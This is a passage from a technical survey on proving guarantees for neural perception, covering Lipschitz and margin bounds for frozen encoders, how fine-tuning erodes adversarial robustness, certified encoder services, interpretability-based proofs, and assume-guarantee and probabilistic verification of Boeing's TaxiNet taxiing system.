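When the image changes from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the encoder's vector changes by $g(x+\delta) - g(x)$, and the score for class $i$ changes by the dot product of $W_i$ with that change. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so no score can change by more than the length of the longest row of $W$ times the length of $g(x+\delta) - g(x)$.

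Suppose no score changes by more than $t$. Then $f_y$ changes by at most $t$. The logarithm also changes by at most $t$, because raising every score by $t$ multiplies the sum inside it by $e^t$, which adds exactly $t$. The loss therefore changes by at most $2t$, meaning it has a Lipschitz constant of 2.

Averaging over $n$ images gives

$$\text{rise in loss} \;\le\; 2 \cdot \max_i \|W_i\| \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{\delta} \|g(x_k+\delta) - g(x_k)\|.$$

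The last factor is the encoder's sensitivity. It doesn't depend on the predictor or any labels, so the supplier could measure it on a customer's images before the customer trains a predictor.

Nern and colleagues took an encoder with 46 million weights, which other researchers had trained to resist such alterations on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They froze it and trained a linear predictor for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The sensitivity was 0.98 and the longest row of weights had length 4.4, so the loss could rise by at most $2 \times 4.4 \times 0.98 \approx 8.6$. An actual attack raised it by 0.74. The bound is correct, but it allows a loss far above the 2.3 or so of a predictor that gives all ten classes equal probability.

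It still shows what an engineer can change. A penalty on large weights cut the longest row to 2.1, and the measured rise in loss fell to 0.46, with the encoder unchanged.

The full theorem covers a distribution of images instead of a fixed set, so its bound includes an extra term for sampling error, $C\sqrt{\ln(2/\rho)/2n}$, where $C$ is an upper limit on the loss and $\rho$ is the chance that the bound fails. With $n = 10{,}000$ images, $\rho = 5\%$ and $C = 10$, the term adds only 0.14. Like the earlier bound on a probe's error rate, the theorem's bound holds only for the distribution, encoder and predictor tested.

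### When a classification cannot change

The second theorem deals with one image at a time. Suppose class $y$ has the highest score. Class $j$ can overtake it only if the alteration changes the difference between their scores by at least $f_y(x) - f_j(x)$. By the same inequality as before, that difference changes by at most $\|W_y - W_j\|$ times the distance the encoder's vector moved. So the classification stays the same if, for every permitted $\delta$,

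$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \;<\; \min_{j \ne y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|W_y - W_j\|}.$$

The right-hand side is the normalised margin, the distance from $g(x)$ to the nearest point where another class would tie with $y$. If $y$'s score is 2 higher than $j$'s and their rows differ by a vector of length 4, $y$ still scores higher than $j$ after any change to the encoder's vector of length less than 0.5.

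This is an assume-guarantee contract whose interface is a single distance. The encoder's vector is guaranteed to move less than that distance, and the predictor's answer is guaranteed to stay the same for any smaller movement. For example, suppose the hand detector on the robot arm from the previous section computes $w \cdot g(x)$, the arm slows at a score of 4 or more, and a photograph of a hand scores 5. If $w$ has length 2, the arm will slow for every altered version of that photograph that moves the vector by less than 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover a photograph of a different hand, or of the same hand after it has moved across the bench. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong.

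On CIFAR-10, the frozen encoder and its predictor classified 70.9% of images correctly, and 42.2% correctly under attack. Only 13.4% passed the margin test. Every image that passed also withstood the attack, but the test missed most of the images that withstood it. One reason is that the test assumes the vector could move straight towards the nearest boundary, even if no small change to the image would move it that way. The best result came from an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and a predictor that sorted landscapes and street scenes, where 56.2% of images passed the test and 85.3% withstood a weaker attack.

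Even the 13.4% are not certified, because a certificate needs a proved upper bound on how far the vector can move. Nern and colleagues estimated this distance by running an attack, a program that adjusts $\delta$ over 20 steps to push the vector as far as possible. The result is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.6, the attack moves its vector by 0.5, and a better attack would have moved it by 0.7. The image passes, although the theorem's condition is false. The same problem affects the sensitivity of 0.98 and therefore the figure of 8.6. Every passing image also withstood an attack, but this adds little assurance because that attack used the same search method and could have missed the same alterations.

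### Changed images and changed weights

Both theorems take the encoder's sensitivity as given, but it can change when the images or the encoder's weights change. In the table below, "robust accuracy" is the share of images classified correctly under attack. The attacks on the encoder trained on ImageNet were one-eighth as strong as the others, so the two halves of the table are not comparable.

| Encoder trained on | New task | Robust accuracy, frozen | Robust accuracy, fine-tuned | Sensitivity, frozen | Sensitivity, fine-tuned |
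|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 42.2% | 3.9% | 0.98 | 8.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 56.2% | 40% | 2.11 | 6.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 56.8% | 7.5% | 1.05 | 6.86 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.8% | 38.4% | 15.7 | 12.6 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 63.5% | 53.2 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 85.3% | 85.8% | 2.7 | 3.8 |

The encoder trained on ImageNet had a sensitivity of 1.27 on ImageNet's own photographs, but the same encoder's sensitivity was 15.7 on CIFAR-10. The frozen system still classified 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey pictures of clothes, its accuracy fell from 87% to zero under attack. Enlarging the tiny images to the encoder's input size accounts for part of the effect. With less enlargement the sensitivity fell to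 8.2, still more than six times its value on ImageNet. Milder changes had smaller effects. For example, blurring CIFAR-100 images raised the other encoder's sensitivity from 0.84 to 1.20, and robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5%.

This violates the domain condition, but the problem is fairly manageable because anyone with a sample of the new images can remeasure the sensitivity without labels.

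Fine-tuning breaks the identity condition. When Nern and colleagues trained all the weights of the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 70.9% to 94.2%, but robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 3.9%. When they trained the linear predictor first and then all the weights together, robust accuracy was 1.4%. Either method would have looked like a large improvement to a team that measured only accuracy on unaltered images.

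Both results are consistent with the theorems, which hold for the new encoder with its new sensitivity of 8.93, but the old measurement no longer applies. A bound on the effect of fine-tuning could have let us keep using it. If fine-tuning moves the encoder's vector by at most $\eta$ on every image, the sensitivity can rise by at most $2\eta$, because the vectors for the original and altered images each shift by at most $\eta$. Here it rose by about 8. If 0.98 was close to the true sensitivity, fine-tuning must have moved some vectors by at least about 4, several times as far as a typical attack moved them on the original encoder.

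Fine-tuning the ImageNet encoder raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 15.8% to 38.4%, or to 44.5% when the predictor was trained first. On Fashion-MNIST, the same two methods raised it from 0% to 63.5% and 73.9%. Robust accuracy hardly changed on the landscapes and street scenes. A plausible explanation is that nothing in fine-tuning on ordinary images specifically preserves an encoder's stability, but this encoder had little stability to lose on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Nern and colleagues suggest that high sensitivity before training may show where fine-tuning is worth trying. However, they found no way to use it to predict how robust the fine-tuned system would be, and six cases are too few to settle the matter.

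*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains, for two-layer networks, why robustness can carry over to a new task when the encoder stays frozen. In its model, each input contains a few active features out of many possible ones. Ordinary training can produce hidden units that respond to several features at once. When one of these features switches a unit on, an attacker can add a trace of another, which the unit will pass along. Adversarial training, which means training on altered inputs, makes this attack harder by favouring units that each respond to one feature or very few. A predictor trained on ordinary data can then inherit the encoder's robustness. Interpretability researchers look for single-feature units because they are easier to understand. The proof relies on this same property, but it covers only small networks and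 artificial data.

### Deep networks after the encoder

In a VLM or a robot policy, dozens of layers follow the encoder. The same argument extends to them if each layer has a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the layers after the encoder have constants $L_1, \dots, L_m$, then

$$\|h(g(x+\delta)) - h(g(x))\| \;\le\; L_1 L_2 \cdots L_m \,\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|,$$

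where $h$ is everything after the encoder.

As an invented example, suppose there are 20 such layers, and the system behaves correctly as long as its output moves by less than 5. If each layer can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, all 20 together can stretch them by about 3,300, so the encoder's vector may move by at most 0.0015. The CIFAR-100 encoder's average of 0.98 is about 650 times too large. With a factor of 1.1, the limit would be 0.74, still below 0.98. No realistic choice of numbers helps much unless nearly every layer has a stretch factor close to 1.

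The formula is so pessimistic because it treats every layer as stretching the error by the most it can, even when the layers stretch in different directions. For example, if one layer doubles the first number in a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, together they change nothing. Their true combined constant is 1, but multiplying their separate constants gives 4. With ten such pairs, the formula allows an error to grow about a million times, though the network returns its input exactly.

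Self-attention also makes a guarantee harder to prove. Its mixing weights depend on products of the tokens, so it can stretch distances more when the tokens are larger, and no finite constant bounds this stretching for all inputs. A proof would first have to limit the size of the tokens. Developers can put an adversarially trained CLIP encoder into a VLM and test the resulting system with attacks, but they can't use this formula to certify it.

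Better methods calculate bounds that hold near a single image, where many of a network's units behave almost linearly. These bounds are much tighter, but each image needs a new calculation.

### Encoders that come with a certificate

*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) uses such a method to prove the upper bound that the attack could not establish. In its setting, a company runs an encoder on its own servers, and customers build classifiers on it. The company keeps the encoder's weights private, so a customer cannot analyse the complete system.

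In their solution, the company answers two kinds of query. The first returns the vector for an image, as existing services do. Before making the second, the customer works out the distance $R_F$ that the vector can move without changing the classifier's answer. The customer then sends the image and $R_F$, and the company returns a radius $R$ with a proof that no change to the image smaller than $R$ moves the vector by as much as $R_F$. The classifier therefore gives the same answer for every image within $R$ of the original.

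To find $R$, the server tries a radius and uses a verification method called CROWN to calculate lower and upper bounds on each number in the encoder's output that hold for every image within that radius. From these bounds it computes the furthest the output vector could move. If that distance is below $R_F$, the server tries a larger radius, and otherwise a smaller one, until it has found $R$ to within 0.001. The resulting $R$ may be smaller than the true safe radius but never larger.

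On CIFAR-10, dividing the system this way gave an average certified radius of 0.138, compared with 0.157 when Qu and colleagues analysed the encoder and classifier together with full access to both. So a supplier and a customer who exchange only vectors and distances can keep almost 90% of the certified radius. This is about the most encouraging result available for the idea of a reusable component claim.

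The encoder needed special training, though. Qu and colleagues added a penalty on the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. This product is a very uninformative bound on a deep network, but it works well as a training penalty. An encoder trained without the penalty had an average certified radius of 0.012, and one trained on adversarial examples had only 0.016. The second encoder may still have been robust, because the certified radius measures only what CROWN could prove. The penalty apparently makes networks easier to verify, but too strong a penalty reduces ordinary accuracy.

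A radius of 0.138 is also small. It measures the length of the whole change to an image when colour values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that length shifts each value by about two-thirds of one brightness step. The encoder has four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with roughly 550,000 weights in all. SigLIP is about 700 times larger. The classifiers had only two hidden layers, whereas a VLM has a whole language model in that position.

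### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

None of these certificates requires anyone to understand what the encoder's features mean. Researchers have separately studied whether understanding can make a proof possible when calculation alone would take too long.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention layer, to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Trying all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs proves a model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, and takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations per model. This method requires no understanding of how the model works, but it soon becomes infeasible for longer lists or larger vocabularies.

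They then worked out how the models do the task. Each model attends mostly to the largest number, with the attention weight growing by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in value, and copies whatever it attends to. Part of this structure allows a shorter proof. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of several wrong numbers can't distort the output more than the worst of them would alone. So if the model is right on the relevant inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on those with four. This proof takes $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees accuracy of at least 95.3%.

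Shorter proofs need a more detailed explanation and guarantee less. A proof that uses nearly everything Gross and colleagues learned takes $2^{21}$ operations and guarantees 70.2% accuracy. Without one mathematical trick for combining worst cases, the same approach guarantees only 34.9%. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better when the simplified description fitted the model more closely. This makes the proof an unusually strict test of an explanation, because even a plausible explanation guarantees less accuracy if it ignores part of the network.

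The parts it ignores are the main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger models. Gross and colleagues replaced several of a model's matrices with simple approximations, each with a small error. The real errors mostly failed to add up, but no one could explain why briefly enough for a proof, so the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy was practically zero. Multiplying Lipschitz constants causes the same problem, but here it arose in a network with one layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists.

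Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing explanations of the same networks into proofs, and its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained and proved how one kind of layer that earlier analyses had left unexplained helps a network add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock.

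*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) aims at larger models. Its main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. The paper outlines how to generate a proof about such a model automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes all of a network's layers with one set of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the description's error after layer $l$, the proof uses

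$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant and $e_l$ is the new error that arises there. Within a single layer of the type the paper analyses in detail, the bounds say something useful. For the whole model they say nothing.

Part of $e_l$ comes from features acting on the same unit at the same time, which descriptions of individual features leave out. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of a unit's total input from features. A training penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The trade-off between this share and reconstruction accuracy was similar in a TinyStories model with 124 million weights and across Pythia language models spanning three orders of magnitude in size, though the paper gives no useful bound for any of these models as a whole. Keeping only the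 strongest feature at each unit preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered with a penalised crosscoder, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. So researchers can train a feature dictionary to be more useful for proofs, much as Qu and colleagues did with an encoder. The method still lacks a worked-out treatment of attention, which every Vision Transformer uses.

A more modest aim is to prove that an explanation is right for a small region of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this for circuits, subsets of a network's parts that supposedly account for its behaviour. It gives the circuit and the full network the same input and uses a verifier to prove that their outputs stay close for every image in a region around some sample images. The usual check holds the parts outside the circuit constant and tests whether the circuit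 still gives nearly the same output on the samples alone.

On small image classifiers, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by the usual method passed this stricter test of staying close to the full network throughout the region, depending on the dataset. Hadad and colleagues checked each step with the verifier, and all the circuits they found this way passed. These circuits were slightly larger, with an average of 19 parts instead of 16 for CIFAR-10. But finding one took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for the usual method, and they acknowledge that verifiers remain limited on state-of-the-art models.

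## Verified case studies with neural perception

A verifier that needs 50 minutes for a small image classifier will not scale to a robot's vision system, but engineers can sometimes prove a system safe without analysing its network. In 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed contracts for a car at a red light, starting by looking for regions of images where the network's label provably stays the same. They left open how to use such regions to prove that the car is safe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead analyses everything except perception and calculates what perception would have to get right for the system to be safe.

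One case study is of an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. From each camera image, a 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A controller made of ordinary code uses these estimates to steer the plane straight, left or right. The plane must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line or point more than 35 degrees away from it. TaxiNet's outputs always lie within these limits, so they cannot show that the plane has left the taxiway.

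### Working backwards from the taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues split the system into two parts, one with the controller and the plane's movements and the other with the camera and TaxiNet. To keep the model finite, they divide the taxiway into three bands (left, middle and right) and the heading into three ranges (left, straight and right), which gives nine possible estimates.

The analysis first checks the controller with perfect estimates and finds no errors, so any failure must come from perception. It then allows the estimates to take any value, however wrong, and adds an error state for leaving the taxiway or turning too far.

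Some errors become unavoidable before they happen. If the plane is in the left band and heading left, and the controller has just ordered it to go straight, no later estimate can prevent the error. The algorithm therefore traces each error back, through the steps that perception doesn't control, to the last estimate that could have prevented it, and forbids that estimate in that situation. It also forbids any sequence of events that could end either safely or in an error, and allows everything else.

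The result is the weakest assumption about the camera and TaxiNet that keeps the plane safe. This assumption can be written as a short table, shown here for the middle and left bands. The right side mirrors the left.

| Plane's true state | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle band, heading straight | Any | 9 |
| Middle band, heading left | Straight on, or turn right | 6 |
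| Left band, heading straight | Straight on, or turn right | 6 |
| Left band, heading left | Turn right | 3 |

In the last row, the controller turns right for three estimates. One is correct, one has only the heading wrong, and one has only the band wrong. An accuracy test would count the last two as mistakes, but the plane is safe with any of the three. Boeing is using specifications like these to help draft requirements for the network, which normally has none beyond its labelled training images.

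The calculation uses no images or weights, so its running time depends on how many different estimates the network can output, not on the network's size. With nine possible estimates, the model of the controller and plane has 99 states and the analysis takes less than a tenth of a second. With 303, the model has 92,709 states and the analysis takes 82 seconds on a laptop.

The assume-guarantee rule also requires a proof that the camera and TaxiNet satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this proof infeasible because it would have to cover the network, the camera and the weather, so they suggest testing instead. An engineer can run TaxiNet on an image with a known true position and look up whether the estimate is acceptable. The system would be safe if every image the plane will encounter passed, but a test set covers only some of them.

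### Monitoring the assumption in operation

The assumption can also serve as a monitor that aborts taxiing when an estimate violates it. But the table depends on the plane's true position, which the system doesn't know, so Păsăreanu and colleagues compute a stricter assumption that depends only on the estimates.

The monitor can detect a dangerous estimate without access to the true value because the plane in the model starts from a known position and responds to each command in exactly one way. The estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine the position, so the monitor can track the plane without a camera. The assumption has seven states, one for each situation the plane can reach.

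The guarantee therefore depends on the model of how the plane moves. If a gust of wind or a slippery surface puts the real plane somewhere the model doesn't predict, the monitor may allow an estimate that takes it off the taxiway. Aborting also has to be safe, which is plausible for a plane that can brake on the ground but less so for a robot carrying hot oil.

The monitor also does not guarantee that the plane will complete its journey. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the model checker PRISM to confirm that the model with the monitor never breaks either safety requirement. But the probability of an abort approached 1 as the journey grew longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two versions of TaxiNet. The paper's error rates show why. When the plane is in the middle and heading straight, there is a 29% chance that the estimate makes the controller turn right. After that turn, the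 next estimate fails to bring the plane back about a quarter of the time. Counting errors in the other direction too, the monitor has roughly an 8% chance of aborting within two decisions.

### Replacing perception with a table of error rates

Another approach is to accept that dangerous estimates will occur and calculate how often they lead to an accident. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing and counted its estimates for each true state. Of the 7,035 images in which the plane was heading straight, TaxiNet classified 67.5% correctly, 30.4% as heading left and 2.1% as heading right.

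Such a table is a probabilistic abstraction of perception. It replaces the camera and the network with the probability of each estimate in each true state. Combined with the controller and the model of the plane, it gives a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. PRISM can then calculate, in under a tenth of a second, the chance that the plane leaves the taxiway within 30 steps.

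The result depends on how accurate the table is. For example, TaxiNet never placed any of the 629 images from the far right of the taxiway on the left. The model gives this mistake a probability of zero, but its absence from 629 images only shows, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below about 0.5%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the chance of an accident, but could not get past four steps in two hours. The intervals left out mistakes that never appeared in the data. The analysis also assumes that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution.

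The study uses TaxiNet's internals only in a run-time guard, which applies rules about the activity of neurons near the output to predict when an estimate will be more than a metre or 5 degrees wrong. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another. The guard passed 82.1% of the images, and on these TaxiNet's heading estimate was right 76% of the time, compared with 70% without the guard. Software extracted the rules without anyone having to know what the neurons represent.

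### Separate tables for separate conditions

A single table covering all lighting conditions can hide large differences in accuracy between them. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided Boeing's images by lighting and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly on 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

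In the dark, TaxiNet also tended to estimate the plane's heading as too far left, which makes the controller steer too far right. When the plane was in the centre and heading straight, TaxiNet was correct 499 times and estimated "left" 621 times. When the plane was heading right, TaxiNet was correct 84 times and estimated "straight" 188 times.

Watson and colleagues therefore build one table per condition. Let $\alpha_e(y \mid s)$ be the share of images from state $s$, under condition $e$, for which the network gives the estimate $y$. The chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step is

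$$P_e(s, s') = \sum_{y \,:\, s \to s'} \alpha_e(y \mid s),$$

where the sum includes every estimate that makes the controller move the plane from $s$ to $s'$. A scenario is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps of bright light. The 20th power of the matrix $P_e$ gives two things for each starting state: the chance of an accident during the scenario, collected in a vector $b$, and the chances of ending in each of the safe states, collected in a matrix $A$. For two scenarios in a row, the chance of an accident is

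$$b_1 + A_1 b_2,$$

the chance of failing in the first plus the chance of surviving it and failing in the second. An engineer can analyse each scenario once and then combine the results in any order.

The next table gives the worst-case chance of an accident over 40 steps. "Centred" means the plane has at least a 90% chance of starting in the centre and heading straight, and "far right" means it has at least a 90% chance of starting at the far right.

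| Lighting | Centred start | Far-right start |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

From a centred start, the single table overstates the danger by day about tenfold and understates it at night by almost half.

The second case study is a simulated car based on F1Tenth, a racing competition for model cars. A small network estimates the car's position from 21 laser distance readings. The scenarios are straights, left turns and right turns, and an accident means hitting the edge of the track or running out of time. From a good start, the chance of an accident was zero over four straights, 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns.

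A track with a right turn, two straights and only one left turn had a 51.4% chance of an accident, higher than for four left turns in a row, probably because the car reaches the left turn in a bad position. Measuring each kind of turn separately and multiplying the success rates would have missed this. The matrix $A$ accounts for it by recording where each scenario leaves the car.

Designers often don't know the order of conditions in advance. For this case Watson and colleagues prove a further rule. Suppose there is a set of starting conditions from which every scenario has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of an accident, and suppose that a car or plane that survives a scenario is always back in that set. Then any sequence of $k$ scenarios has at most a chance

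$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^k$$

of an accident. For tracks made of straights and right turns, they found such a set with $\epsilon = 0.13$. The bound for four segments is then 43%, far above the 6.9% calculated directly for four right turns. With left turns included, $\epsilon$ rises to 0.74 and the bound is practically useless. For a plane in any mixture of bright and dark, it is 0.306 per scenario, so the bound reaches 97% after ten scenarios.

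Watson and colleagues advise taking the probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models of the plane and car are crude. The comparison between conditions seems more reliable than the absolute figures. The method covers only the listed conditions. It allows for light that changes unpredictably between bright and dark, but not for fog if nobody collected images in fog.

### Small error rates over many decisions

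The same formula applies to single decisions, such as the software agent's clicks in the earlier example. With an independent 0.1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

At six decisions a second, 1,000 steps take less than three minutes. To reduce the chance of any error in those steps to 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000 per step. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 300,000 independent images without a mistake.

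Real errors are rarely independent, since glare that spoils one image usually spoils the next. Suppose the average error rate is still 0.1% but errors come in runs of ten. A run then starts about once in 10,000 steps, and the chance of encountering a run within 1,000 steps falls to about 10%. If a single error is enough to cause an accident, this correlation makes the system safer.

But most physical systems can tolerate a brief error. The robot arm described earlier can miss one image of a hand if its warning zone is large enough, and the taxiing plane can survive any single bad estimate when it is centered and heading straight. If it takes two consecutive errors to create a danger, the probability of such a pair in 1,000 steps is about 0.1% when errors are independent, but still about 10% when they come in runs of ten. So a system that relies on tolerating brief errors needs evidence about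 how long errors last, which an accuracy figure doesn't provide.

TaxiNet's run-time guard illustrates the risk of assuming that rejections are independent. The guard rejects 17.9% of images, and in the model the system aborts after ten rejections in a row. If rejections are independent, the chance that the guard rejects ten particular images in a row is about 3 in 100 million. If a dirty lens affects all ten images, that chance could be close to 100%.

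Watson and colleagues' separate tables address part of this problem. Using one table for all images implies that the light changes at random from one image to the next, while separate tables allow darkness to last. But within each condition, the estimate in the model still depends only on the current state. If a patch of oil on the taxiway misleads TaxiNet in five consecutive images, the model treats these as five independent errors.

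### What could take the place of the table in a VLA

These analyses require a small output with a fixed meaning, a way to find out the true value, and measured error rates. They don't require an explanation of how the network works. Fine-tuning poses no special difficulty, because an engineer can run the fine-tuned network on the same images and replace the table of error rates. The use condition is as easy to check as it is for a hand detector wired to the brakes.

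A VLA has no comparably simple interface between its encoder and its policy. TaxiNet's table has 15 rows and 15 columns, one for each combination of five bands and three headings. Even if we rounded each of a Large encoder's 262,144 numbers per image to a single bit, there would be $2^{262144}$ possible outputs. These numbers also have no true values to compare them with, whereas a plane's distance from the centre line can be measured.

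*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026), a research agenda, recommends a small interface between perception and planning in cars, drones and robots that use large pretrained models, including vision-language-action models (VLAs). Perception would produce an explicit description of the scene, listing objects, positions and relations. A contract would specify the units, the uncertainty, the conditions under which the description is reliable, and what happens when the system can't interpret the scene. Engineers could then verify the planning code that reads the description. After an update to the perception model, they would need to recheck only whether it still meets the contract.

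This would make a VLA more like TaxiNet, but it would lose much of what makes VLAs attractive, because the policy could no longer use details that the description omits. Zheng and colleagues point out that if perception leaves a pedestrian out of the description, all later reasoning can be formally correct and still be wrong about the world.

The agenda also includes the Simplex architecture, which leaves the VLA intact. A powerful but unverified controller runs the machine while a monitor checks stated safety conditions. If a condition fails, the monitor blocks the action or hands control to a simple, verified controller, which might just brake. The VLA's internal vectors then need no contract. But the monitor still has to detect, for instance, whether a hand is near the gripper, so it needs a small output with known error rates. A hand detector built on the shared encoder could supply that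 output, so a component claim about the encoder would be useful here. The agenda contains no experiments, and it lists as unsolved the problem of combining proofs, test results and statistical estimates into a single claim about a system.

A third possibility is to express what the vectors contain in words. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP as a dictionary for another network's vectors. For each concept, such as "metallic", they average CLIP's text vectors for several captions that mention it, which gives a direction. They then train a linear map, with a constant offset, from the other network's vectors to CLIP's image vectors. A concept is stronger in an image if the mapped vector points more closely in that concept's direction. This lets them write specifications such as

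$$\text{predict(truck)} \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears},$$

meaning that whenever the network answers "truck", wheels must be more strongly present than ears.

The case study uses an image classifier with ten classes and 18 concepts. The classifier's encoder turns each image into 512 numbers, and a single linear layer, the head, picks the class. The theorem makes it enough to verify the head over a chosen set of encoder vectors. Comparing two concepts reduces to a linear inequality, so a standard solver checks each specification in a few seconds, however large the encoder is.

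The set is hard to choose. Mangal and colleagues used boxes that span the range of each of the 512 numbers over a group of images. Most of such a box consists of combinations that no image produces, and the solver often finds its counterexamples there. Smaller boxes gave smaller violations, but for trucks and cars, the only boxes in which every specification held contained a single vector each. The domain condition arises here too, but it applies to the encoder's outputs instead of to images.

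The proofs also concern how CLIP represents concepts such as wheels, not whether an image actually contains them. The linear map from the classifier's vectors to CLIP's space accounts for 78.6% of the variation in CLIP's vectors, and it fails outright for some images. CLIP correctly recognised one image as a plane, but the classifier's vector for that image came out as a ship after mapping. Such concepts would need an error table like TaxiNet's before they could be used as a robot's interface.

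In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) use the same concepts for a more modest purpose, finding faults. For each image that the classifier gets wrong and CLIP gets right, they check whether the classifier's mapped vector would also have led CLIP to the right answer. If so, they attribute the error to the head, and otherwise to the encoder. About 60% of ordinary misclassifications came from the head, so even a sound guarantee about the encoder would not have prevented them. For deliberately altered images, about 90% of errors came from the encoder.

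Hu and colleagues also built a run-time monitor, which records how concepts rank against each other in a new image and compares that pattern with those of past successes and failures. It detected misclassifications with about 80% accuracy. Suppose a monitor caught 80% of the errors of a system with an independent 0.1% chance of error at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one undetected error would still be 18%.

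## Experiments on whether learned features still fit after fine-tuning

Rebuilding a dictionary of features after fine-tuning takes far more computation than rebuilding TaxiNet's error table. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Google's Gemma 2 language models. Training them took over a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3. Researchers have therefore tested whether an SAE trained on the original model still works on fine-tuned versions of it. Most of the tests use language models, where developers turn a "base" model, trained only to predict text, into a "chat" model by training it further on conversations.

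### The standard experiment

The researcher trains an SAE on the vectors from one layer of the base model and then leaves it unchanged. The fine-tuned model processes some new text, and the SAE rewrites each vector $x$ from the same layer as $\hat x$. The first measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \|x-\hat x\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x-\bar x\|^2},$$

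where $\bar x$ is the average vector. This is $1 - R^2$. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than always answering $\bar x$.

The second measure is added loss, which is how much worse the model predicts the next word when $\hat x$ replaces $x$ inside it. The baseline is an SAE trained directly on the fine-tuned model.

Papers define FVU differently. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) divides the error by the average squared length of $x$ instead of the variance of $x$. If the average vector accounts for 90% of that squared length, an FVU of 0.5 becomes 0.05 under this definition, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

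*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the original model's SAEs to four versions of Gemma 3 1B, each fine-tuned for a different task. As the paper argues, any change in an SAE's readings must come from the model, because the SAE stays fixed. But FVU and added loss don't compare the readings for the same input before and after fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning made an encoder produce its old hand vectors for cups and its old cup vectors for hands. The SAE would reconstruct these vectors as well as before, and neither measure would reveal that the "hand" feature now responds to cups.

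A good fit therefore shows that the new vectors are still combinations of the old features. The identity condition also requires each input to activate those features about as strongly as it did in the model researchers studied.

### From base models to chat models

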